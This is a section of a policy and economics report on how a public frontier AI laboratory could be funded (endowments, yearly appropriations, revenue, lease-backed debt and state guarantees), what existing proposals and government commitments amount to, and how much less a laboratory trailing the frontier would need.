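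### Why a laboratory might still want an endowment

An endowment is politically attractive because a government that has handed over the capital cannot threaten to withhold next year's money when the laboratory publishes something unwelcome. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, makes this case for a much smaller body, a research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. He wants an irrevocable endowment to separate the funder from the research.

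His main example of the danger is the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the American government on a budget of $10 million. Less than two years after setting it up, the government renamed it and gave it a different mission. In contrast, Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post.

The formula shows why an endowment suits these bodies better than a frontier laboratory. Wallsten's institute would need $252 million if its costs stayed constant, or $420 million if they rose 2% a year. Its main expense is salaries, which do not multiply every year.

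An endowment does not guarantee that an institution will survive. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and Wallsten attributes the closure to a poor fit with the university's governance, since the institute still had money and its research was influential. He also warns against relying on a single funder, even a well-meaning one, and wants his own institute designed so its founders can close it if it stops being useful.

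That last concern is more serious for a laboratory that trains frontier models than for a group of scholars. A yearly budget vote is one of the few ways a parliament can restrain a laboratory whose work it comes to consider dangerous. An irrevocable endowment would protect the laboratory from budget cuts made for good political reasons as well as bad ones.

A state could compromise by endowing only the costs that grow slowly and paying for compute in some other way. At a 5% return, a $15 billion fund would pay out about $430 million a year indefinitely, rising 2% annually. Cottier and colleagues estimate the median cost of a researcher up to 2023 at $330,000 a year. At that rate, the fund would cover about 1,300 people, though researchers probably cost more now. The laboratory would keep its staff and its safety research whatever happened to its compute budget.

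### Appropriations

A fund for five runs would need $48 billion if costs grow 2.4-fold and $176 billion if they grow 3.5-fold, and nobody can know the growth factor when the fund opens. A parliament that votes money each year needs to know only the next year's price, and it can stop when that price exceeds what the work is worth to it.

States can fund a shared laboratory for decades. European states founded the particle physics laboratory CERN in 1954 and still fund it, with an annual budget that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative puts at $1.2 billion. But that is a tenth of what the laboratory described above would spend in its first year, and CERN's members have not had to more than double their contributions every year.

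Yearly votes also fit badly with the contracts through which frontier developers obtain compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases through the chip designer Broadcom that carry about $161 billion in rent and that it cannot cancel except on default. A laboratory funded year by year might manage a contract like Anthropic's with SpaceXAI, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After an initial period, either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, so the laboratory would risk losing its compute if the supplier left.

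### Revenue and share sales

Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating costs in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for the period. In the second quarter the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and resellers' fees leave 66 cents for research, staff and overheads.

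Few laboratories earn as much. In 2025, revenue covered about 17% of spending at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and it could pay its rapidly growing training costs only because its revenue was growing faster.

Investors have made up the difference, now on a scale that few states have considered. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) adds that existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, and that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon invested another $26 billion privately. The company therefore received about $105 billion before fees. By the formula, that would be just enough to fund a laboratory for three years if it spent $12 billion in the first year and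 multiplied its spending by 2.4 each year after that.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also expects its laboratory to become financially independent within three to four years, with income from licences, leased infrastructure, services and compliance certificates. It would sell non-voting shares so that private investors could not control the laboratory.

Participating states would sign contracts in advance to buy the laboratory's products. Taxpayers would still pay, but a government cannot cancel a contract as easily as it can cut a yearly grant. The larger difficulty is that a laboratory dependent on sales has to release competitive products quickly, and a state may have founded it to avoid that pressure.

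### Borrowing against leases

The formula uses rental prices for each run and each year's budget. A laboratory that buys its own equipment has to pay much earlier. If two-thirds of a $12 billion annual budget went on compute, the laboratory would need $8 billion of compute a year, which corresponds to about $36 billion of construction and equipment in Epoch AI's model of a large data centre. With lease finance, someone else pays that sum upfront.

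According to Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic, the company announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to the programme in two parts, each with a guarantee from a richer company.

The first part is $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. They release the loan in about 16 stages as the equipment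 arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the collateral.

Broadcom, which helps design the chips and profits from selling them, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it then pays the guaranteed lenders whatever they are still owed. Quartz (2026) describes that obligation as covering the full balance, while Epoch AI cites a reported maximum of $29 billion, which is close to the full balance.

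| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6.0B | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | yes |
| A2, repaid first | $24.0B | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5B | 8.5% | no |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the A2 and B interest rates is worth $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders also have first claim on the money. The B notes are more surprising, because investors lent $4.5 billion against only Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

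The other lenders wanted more because the rent would be large relative to Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic repaid the whole debt in five equal yearly payments at an average of 6% interest, the rent would be roughly $8.2 billion a year, almost as much as the company's entire revenue when it announced the programme.

The second part is $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google backs the lease payments at all five sites. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer TeraWulf promises to finish the buildings, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease, and Google can pay missed rent or take over the lease. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf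 shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion of debt for that site, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

Apollo (2026) announced the chip deal as the first under a joint platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts for leading laboratories by 2028. In October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide another $63 billion for Broadcom chips that Anthropic will lease, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Broadcom again supports the senior debt of about $43.5 billion.

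The Straits Times reports that earlier deals of this kind raised concern about companies propping each other up, because a setback at one could spread to its partners. The journalists Campbell and Pau call Broadcom's guarantee a bigger gamble than similar financing by Nvidia, which has much more money.

### Could a state guarantee do the same?

Epoch AI does not discuss states, so the rest of this argument is inferred from the Anthropic deals. A state with good credit could probably take Broadcom's place. Lenders would trust it at least as much as Broadcom, the laboratory's vehicle could borrow at close to the state's own rate, and the state would not have to raise tens of billions of dollars before the first run.

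Broadcom expects never to pay on its guarantee, because Anthropic has customers. But a public laboratory without customers would pay its rent with state money, so the state would be guaranteeing its own payments. The guarantee would be a certain expense spread over five years, and it would not reduce the totals above, which already assume rental prices.

A state guarantee of a five-year lease would give the laboratory some of the independence that an endowment offers, without the capital an endowment requires. A later government would save nothing on compute by cutting the laboratory's budget, because the lenders would have to be repaid anyway. It could still cut salaries, though, and the chips would be of little use without researchers.

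A guarantee may also be an expensive way for a state to borrow. Meta used a similar structure for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, where a joint venture issued $27 billion of bonds and Meta promised to cover investors' losses if it gave up its lease. Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reports that the bonds pay 6.58%, compared with 5.5% on Meta's own comparable debt. Meta pays the difference, about $290 million a year, largely to keep the debt off its balance sheet. A state that borrowed in its own name and bought the chips would avoid this premium. It might still prefer a guarantee if its budget rules count borrowing but not guarantees, although taxpayers would carry much the same risk.

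That risk is greatest when the state can least afford it. Suppose the laboratory borrows the full price of the chips and repays it in five equal payments at 6%, while the chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve. After two years it would still owe about $22 billion on chips worth about $16 billion, and if it closed, the guarantor would have to cover most of the $6 billion gap. Quartz reports that the Anthropic vehicle also put in some equity, which would narrow the gap. But if a slump in AI spending had cut the chips' price to a quarter of that $16 billion, the gap would be $18 billion. In a slump, a laboratory that relied on revenue would also lose customers, and a parliament would be most tempted to close a laboratory that relied on public money.

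Staying at the frontier would require a new guarantee for each generation of chips. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but it warns that the risk rises if Broadcom supports several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times. The second Anthropic deal came less than five months after the first and was nearly twice as large. A state that backed its laboratory at that pace would take on liabilities faster than it repaid them, and if its credit rating fell, it would pay more interest on its other borrowing.

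## How much money have proposals for public AI laboratories asked for?

In 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative asked for at least $15 billion for its Global Public Benefit AI Lab. Later that year *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, asked for €30–35 billion over three years. Two other proposals, from 2025, give no total. Governments have offered much less. Seven European states launched a laboratory in December 2026 with a little over €1 billion, part of it in kind, and South Korea plans to invest $3.5 billion in a frontier project from 2027.

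### The Global Public Benefit AI Lab

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wants states to found an intergovernmental organisation for AI, with the laboratory as one of its three agencies. Member states would govern the laboratory, and AI companies would join as partners. Together they would try to lead the world, or share the lead, in AI that humans can control.

The Initiative based the $15 billion on the cost of training runs. It noted that several American companies had announced billion-dollar runs for 2024, and it expected $10 billion runs the year after. If its forecast was right, $15 billion was too little, because one $10 billion run would have left $5 billion for everything else, and a laboratory's total budget is probably about 12 times what it spends on final runs.

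The expected $10 billion training runs did not happen. Grok 4, the most expensive run of 2025 with a published cost estimate, cost about a twentieth as much. Therefore, $15 billion would have gone further than the Initiative's reasoning implies. If the first run had cost as much as Grok 4 and costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, the money would have funded a whole laboratory for a little over a year and a half.

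The Initiative also expected the cost of training runs to multiply by 6 to 11 each year, and the laboratory's funding by 5 to 10, but the measured cost of the largest runs has multiplied by only 2.4 to 3.5 a year.

Training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year, which is closer to the Initiative's range, so the Initiative may have mistaken growth in compute for growth in cost. A fund that grew 5-fold a year from $15 billion in 2024 would have reached $375 billion in 2026, and one that grew 10-fold a year would have reached $1.5 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

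The Initiative said funding would have to rise this fast "unless significantly more efficient and advanced AI architectures become available". More efficient methods have appeared. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. But the leading companies' spending kept multiplying, because they used the better methods to build better models. Such methods therefore reduce costs for a laboratory aiming for a fixed level of capability, but they help a laboratory take the lead only if its rivals lack them.

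When the Initiative published the proposal, it was seeking $50,000 to $300,000 from its first investors and preliminary agreements on up to $2 billion. It had consulted the United Nations missions of four African and South American states whose sovereign wealth funds total $130 billion. The initial $15 billion would take 12% of those funds, and one fivefold increase, to $75 billion, would take more than half.

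### CERN for AI

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European AI research body modelled on CERN. Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then wrote their proposal. They report that similar proposals cost between €25 billion and €110 billion.

Juijn and colleagues' proposal is the only one of the four with a full cost model. The institute would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips, and spread them over at most five campuses connected by fast links. They chose this number so that the institute could compete with the leading companies by 2026. The table compares their published figures with those calculated from their stated assumptions.

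| Item | Assumption | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | €13.0B | €13.00B |
| Interconnect | 28% of the chip cost within racks, 15% between them | €5.0B | €5.59B |
| Buildings, cooling, power supply | €14 million per megawatt, 470 megawatts | €6.5B | €6.58B |
| Energy for three years | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% utilisation, 25% overhead | €1.5B | €0.86B |
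| Staff for three years | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5B | €4.50B |
| Other operations | lump sum | €1.0B | €1.00B |
| Total | | €31.5B | €31.53B |

The published energy cost is nearly twice what the assumptions imply and the interconnect cost is too low, but the two differences cancel out. The power figure looks more doubtful, because a rack of 36 Nvidia superchips (72 chips) draws more than 100 kilowatts. At that rate, 200,000 superchips would need at least 556 megawatts, 86 more than the published figure, and buildings for the extra power would cost another €1.2 billion.

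About €24.5 billion of the total is a one-time purchase of equipment and buildings. If that purchase is spread over several years using Epoch AI's factors for data centres, the institute would cost about €7.5 billion a year, or $8.6 billion at $1.15 to the euro. If that is 12 times what it spends on final training runs, it could spend about $0.7 billion a year on them, roughly three fifths of the $1.15 billion projected for the leading run of 2026. A ratio of 6 would allow $1.4 billion, and a ratio of 20 would allow $0.4 billion. The claim that the institute would be competitive by 2026 was therefore optimistic but defensible.

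This would not have stayed true for long. The budget includes no money for a second generation of chips, and the leading training run is projected to cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Rivals' data centres have grown just as quickly. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest single site passed 470 megawatts in the autumn of 2025 and reached about a gigawatt a year later.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) kept the sum of €30–35 billion. The money would come mainly from the EU, the member countries and selected private partners, supplemented by industry funding for particular programmes, licence fees and rent from spare computing capacity.

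### Two proposals without a total

In November 2025, Robinson and colleagues published a blueprint for "AI bridge powers", their term for countries that have talent, data and some compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They say only that the infrastructure will require tens of billions of dollars, based on projected costs of the leading run and the leading cluster. They consider the cost of a continuing programme too high for almost any of these countries to bear alone.

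Robinson and colleagues expect to limit costs by pooling computers that governments already have or plan to build. One is Germany's Jupiter, a public supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips. It would take about 14 months to repeat Grok 4's training run if each chip matched Nvidia's H100 and nobody else used the machine. They also count on the EU having five "gigafactories", AI data centres with more than 100,000 chips each, by 2027. One of those could repeat the run in under four months. They concede that keeping up with the frontier as it advances would probably take significantly more investment.

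*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea combine their national AI efforts in one company, as European states combined their aircraft makers in Airbus. The company would begin with ten people working for three months on existing open models, using 100,000 GPU-hours that would cost about $150,000. Grok 4's training used nearly 2,500 times as many GPU-hours. The researchers' salaries, at $330,000 a year each, would cost over five times as much as the computing.

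Tan and colleagues say that a $2 billion frontier model "is not the minimum viable product", because good open models already exist. The proposed company would first build demand for those models and train its own large models later. They do not estimate the cost of that later stage, but they offer Boeing's 747 programme as a comparison, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money.

They also suggest paying for it by running each national part of the company as a public utility, like a water or electricity company. A regulator would let it earn a fixed return on its computing clusters and research infrastructure in exchange for giving everyone affordable access. Because models age so fast, customers or taxpayers would have to pay off the equipment in two or three years, compared with decades for a dam or a pipeline, which would make the yearly charge high.

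### What governments have committed

Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million and hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years. It supports public-interest AI, such as open datasets and tools, and does not train frontier models.

The EU's largest commitment is the €20 billion for gigafactories. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026. At the cost per chip in the CERN for AI model, a site with 100,000 chips would cost about €6 billion and seven such sites would cost €43 billion, so the EU's money would cover less than half. The sites would also be shared infrastructure, providing computing power but not the staff or research programme of a laboratory.

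France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a step towards a public AI laboratory, on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private initiative for sovereign AI research. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founders have not said how much of that is cash.

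The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip matched an H100, a year's allowance would cover 41% of Grok 4's training run. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that should open in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory plans to research models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, so "frontier" probably refers more to new ideas than to the size of the training runs.

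South Korea's government plans to make a 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) equity investment in a frontier AI project, possibly through a special purpose company with the country's top model developers, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Participating companies must match the sum, which would bring the total to about $7 billion. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, said officials had debated whether to keep giving chips to competing companies or to concentrate everything in one effort. The companies told them that competing at the frontier would require concentration.

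The government's money includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, four times the cost per chip in the CERN for AI model, which includes networks and buildings but is based on an older generation of chips. Officials had not settled the project's structure in October, so the Korean sum may include several years of operation.

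The United States government is funding a different kind of project, the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, which the Energy Department leads. The money supports 278 projects at an average of about $18 million each, too little to pay for a frontier training run.

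### The sums side by side

The table converts euros at $1.15. The last two columns show what each total would buy if all of it were spent on either final training runs, at the $1.15 billion projected for the leading run of 2026, or data centres, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, including the computers. The row for Current AI uses its goal, since its $400 million counts towards that goal.

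| | Total | Years | Per year | Final runs | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed** | | | | | |
| Global Public Benefit AI Lab | $15B or more | 3–4, until self-financing | $3.8–5B | 13 | 0.4 |
| CERN for AI | $35–40B | 3 | $12–13B | 30–35 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Multinational partnership | "tens of billions" | not stated | – | – | – |
| Airbus for AI, first step | $150,000 plus salaries | 0.25 | – | 0 | 0 |
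| **Committed or planned** | | | | | |
| Current AI, goal | $2.5B | 5 | $0.5B | 2 | 0.07 |
| EU gigafactories | $23B | not stated | – | 20 | 0.6 |
| European Future AI Initiative | over $1.2B | 5 | $0.2B | 1 | 0.03 |
| South Korea, public share | $3.5B | not stated | – | 3 | 0.09 |
| Genesis Mission | over $5B | not stated | – | 4 | 0.13 |
| **For comparison** | | | | | |
| CERN, the physics laboratory | – | every year | $1.2B | 1 | 0.03 |

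A laboratory that carried out one leading training run in 2026 would need about $14 billion that year. Only the CERN for AI proposal comes near that amount. Its laboratory would spend about ten times as much a year as CERN, the physics laboratory it is named after. CERN's annual budget would pay for a single final training run. EFAI would spend about a fifth as much as CERN.

### Would governments build it badly or too late?

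Critics of public laboratories doubt that governments can spend such sums well, and the proposers share many of their concerns. Tan and colleagues cite the European cloud project Gaia-X and the battery maker Northvolt as politically driven projects that did not succeed commercially. They add that early EU subsidies for chip factories left companies dependent on the state. To avoid these problems, they propose starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, giving no country a permanent quota of the work, and agreeing in advance on milestones and an orderly shutdown if the company fails. Quotas are the hardest problem to avoid, because a parliament that pays for a cluster will usually want part of it in its own country.

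Juijn and colleagues see the same danger in Europe's habit of dividing its funding into small amounts. One EU programme divided less than €100 million among 16 countries to train models in their own languages. Spreading the work across sites also makes training less efficient, so they would allow no more than five campuses.

The stronger objection is that a public laboratory would take too long to build. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, admit that late infrastructure is "a chronic problem within the EU", from energy and transport to cloud computing. They propose hiring people from industry who have already built large AI clusters. Events since then have favoured the critics. Two years after the proposal for an institute that would compete by 2026, its nearest equivalent has a thirtieth of the proposed funding and has not opened. The gigafactories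 that Robinson and colleagues expected by 2027 were still at the bidding stage in July 2026. These delays show that governments were slow to decide, but they are weaker evidence about how well a laboratory would build once funded.

Juijn and colleagues argue that committing €30 billion before a state knows whether the laboratory works is more cautious than starting small, because a small effort produces an inferior model that hardly anyone uses. Consumer chatbots give some support to this. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France. Juijn and colleagues also use a chart to show returns rising with investment, but its caption acknowledges that the numbers are invented, so the chart illustrates their view but doesn't test it.

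They add that a failed institute could rent its chips to companies and universities. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, so customers would probably have been easy to find that year. But the equipment loses value quickly. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, €18 billion of chips and networking would be worth less than €7 billion after three years. A public laboratory is also most likely to fail in a slump, when rental prices are low.

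Petropoulos and colleagues dismiss as defeatism the doubt that Europe could compete with projects such as Stargate, for which OpenAI and its partners announced $100 billion in January 2025. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that succeeded with relatively few resources, and argue that progress now depends more on reinforcement learning, which gives newcomers an opening. Their argument has not held up well, because the leading companies have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, and each FLOP of it costs more than a FLOP of pre-training.

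Robinson and colleagues reply, more modestly, that even a partnership that missed the frontier would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and leave governments better able to use AI. That is plausible, but a state could get most of this from a much smaller programme, so those benefits do little to justify the cost of frontier runs.

Europe's next chance to fund something larger is the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are negotiating now. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports on an open letter in which 59 entrepreneurs and scientists ask for a dedicated AI allocation, without naming a sum. They warn that money left out of this budget will not be available before 2035. A seven-year budget suits a frontier laboratory badly, because an amount that was generous in 2028 would be far too small by 2031 as long as the cost of training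 runs keeps multiplying.

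## How much less would a laboratory a few months behind the frontier need?

A laboratory that matched the leading models four months late would need about 41% of the leader's budget, and one that matched them a year late would need about 7%. Both figures assume that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. Most newer estimates of that rate are higher, which would lower both percentages further, but those estimates are very uncertain.

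### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Chips deliver about 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, so a training run of fixed size gets cheaper even without better training methods. Gains in algorithmic efficiency also reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, the cost of reaching the capability falls 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5-fold a year. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $220 million after one year and $50 million after two.

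Some of the savings come from the design of the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment of text, and it does much of its arithmetic with short, 8-bit numbers.

Better data probably matters more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most of the gains to it, because developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic data. A stronger model can write that synthetic data to train a weaker one, which is called distillation.

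### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers only pre-training and only models from 2012 to 2023. Such estimates often depend on the assumptions of a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. Epoch AI's article acknowledges that one of its author's own papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any moment. A critic argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

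Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a central rate of sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

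e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> ≈ 6 a year.

The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold rate, while the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold rate.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a widely used benchmark index, it finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

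These lines often run through only a handful of models. In the full version of the post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one score gives a rate of 2-fold a year and another 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result, but the author still found 16-fold and 44-fold without them. The commenter's other objections still apply. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer questions, which a count of training compute misses. The author expected 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

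MIRI's rate is for catching up, so it includes distillation from stronger models, while Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. That makes MIRI's rate more relevant to a laboratory behind the frontier, though it is less reliable. The guess in Epoch AI's article is 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50. A budget should probably use 3-fold as a cautious value and 6-fold as a middle one.

### The follower's share

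Suppose a follower always wants to match the model that the leader trained L years earlier. If the leader's training compute grows c-fold a year, the older run used 1 ÷ c<sup>L</sup> of the compute of the leader's current run. Methods have since improved a-fold a year, so the follower needs only 1 ÷ a<sup>L</sup> of that. Both laboratories buy computing at today's prices, so the same ratio applies to their costs:

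follower's share = 1 ÷ (c × a)<sup>L</sup>.

If c = 5, the growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, and a = 3, then c × a = 15. A laboratory four months, or a third of a year, behind the frontier would need 1 ÷ 15<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.41 times as much as one at the frontier. A laboratory a year behind would need 1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.07 times as much.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 12 months behind |
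|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the follower's methods are as old as the models it matches) | 58% | 34% | 20% |
| 3 | 41% | 16% | 7% |
| 6 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 16 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 60 | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

The share stays the same from year to year, so the follower's costs grow as fast as the leader's. The next table shows this for a whole laboratory. Its starting point is the $1.15 billion projected for the leading run of 2026, multiplied by 12 to include the laboratory's other costs. It assumes 3.5-fold growth in cost and a threefold gain in efficiency.

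| Yearly budget | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $14B | $48B | $169B | $592B |
| 4 months behind | $5.6B | $20B | $69B | $240B |
| 12 months behind | $0.9B | $3.2B | $11B | $39B |

The $15 billion that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative asked for would therefore pay for about three years of a laboratory that stayed a year behind, but the fourth year alone would cost $39 billion. South Korea's $3.5 billion would cover most of the first two years.

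The smallest budgets are probably too low, because staff costs don't shrink in proportion to the training run. A thousand researchers at $330,000 each would cost more than a third of the $0.9 billion budget.

The lag also has a lower limit. A follower that waits for the leader's release before starting its own run will be behind by at least the length of that run, which might be three months, plus the time it takes to work out what the leader did.

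### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good measure of what laboratories behind the frontier achieve. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index.

Four months is probably too short. The leading score on the same index has risen about 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ partly because closed models advance in jumps. If an open model just beats the record that stood before the latest jump, its lag is counted only from the date of that jump, even if the newest closed model is far better.

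Other measurements also point to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot train for. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private tests and may run them less well than the developers do.

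Developers of open models made real progress in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. The newsletter Interconnects also expects open models to stay close behind in coding, but argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up".

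### What following has cost in practice

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known cheaply trained model. DeepSeek calculated its training cost as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. According to its technical report, this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one component to measure its effect.

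*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. But DeepSeek's chip-hour figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general training formulas to a model the size of DeepSeek's and estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours.

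Treating the $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model is a larger mistake. MiniMax and Z.ai, two comparable companies, had annual budgets 6 to 14 times the cost of their final runs. At those ratios, the spending behind DeepSeek-V3 would have been $33 million to $78 million. The cluster was a separate expense. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would have cost $63 million even at the price of an older A100, $30,600 including its share of the servers and network.

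DeepSeek's final run was still very cheap. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The run cost 1.4% as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run of the same year, which cost about $390 million. For a seven-month lag, the follower formula gives a share of 21% with a threefold efficiency gain and 4% with a sixtyfold one. A public laboratory should not plan on repeating DeepSeek's result, because GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive for what it could do and DeepSeek tested its own model.

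The open models that followed used little more compute. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. That much compute would cost $7 million to $32 million at the H800 prices and utilisation Epoch AI assumes. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and used about 11 times as much compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be very different.

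Z.ai's spending can be used to check the formula against a whole budget. The company spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, a rate of about $620 million a year. A leader would have needed an estimated $5.8 billion, twelve times the cost of Grok 4's run, so Z.ai spent about 11% as much. In December 2025 its newest model, GLM-4.7, scored below o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so Z.ai was at least eight months behind. For an eight-month lag, the formula gives 16% with a threefold gain and 10% with a sixfold one. Z.ai's 11% falls within that range, but this check rests on one company and an estimated budget for the leader.

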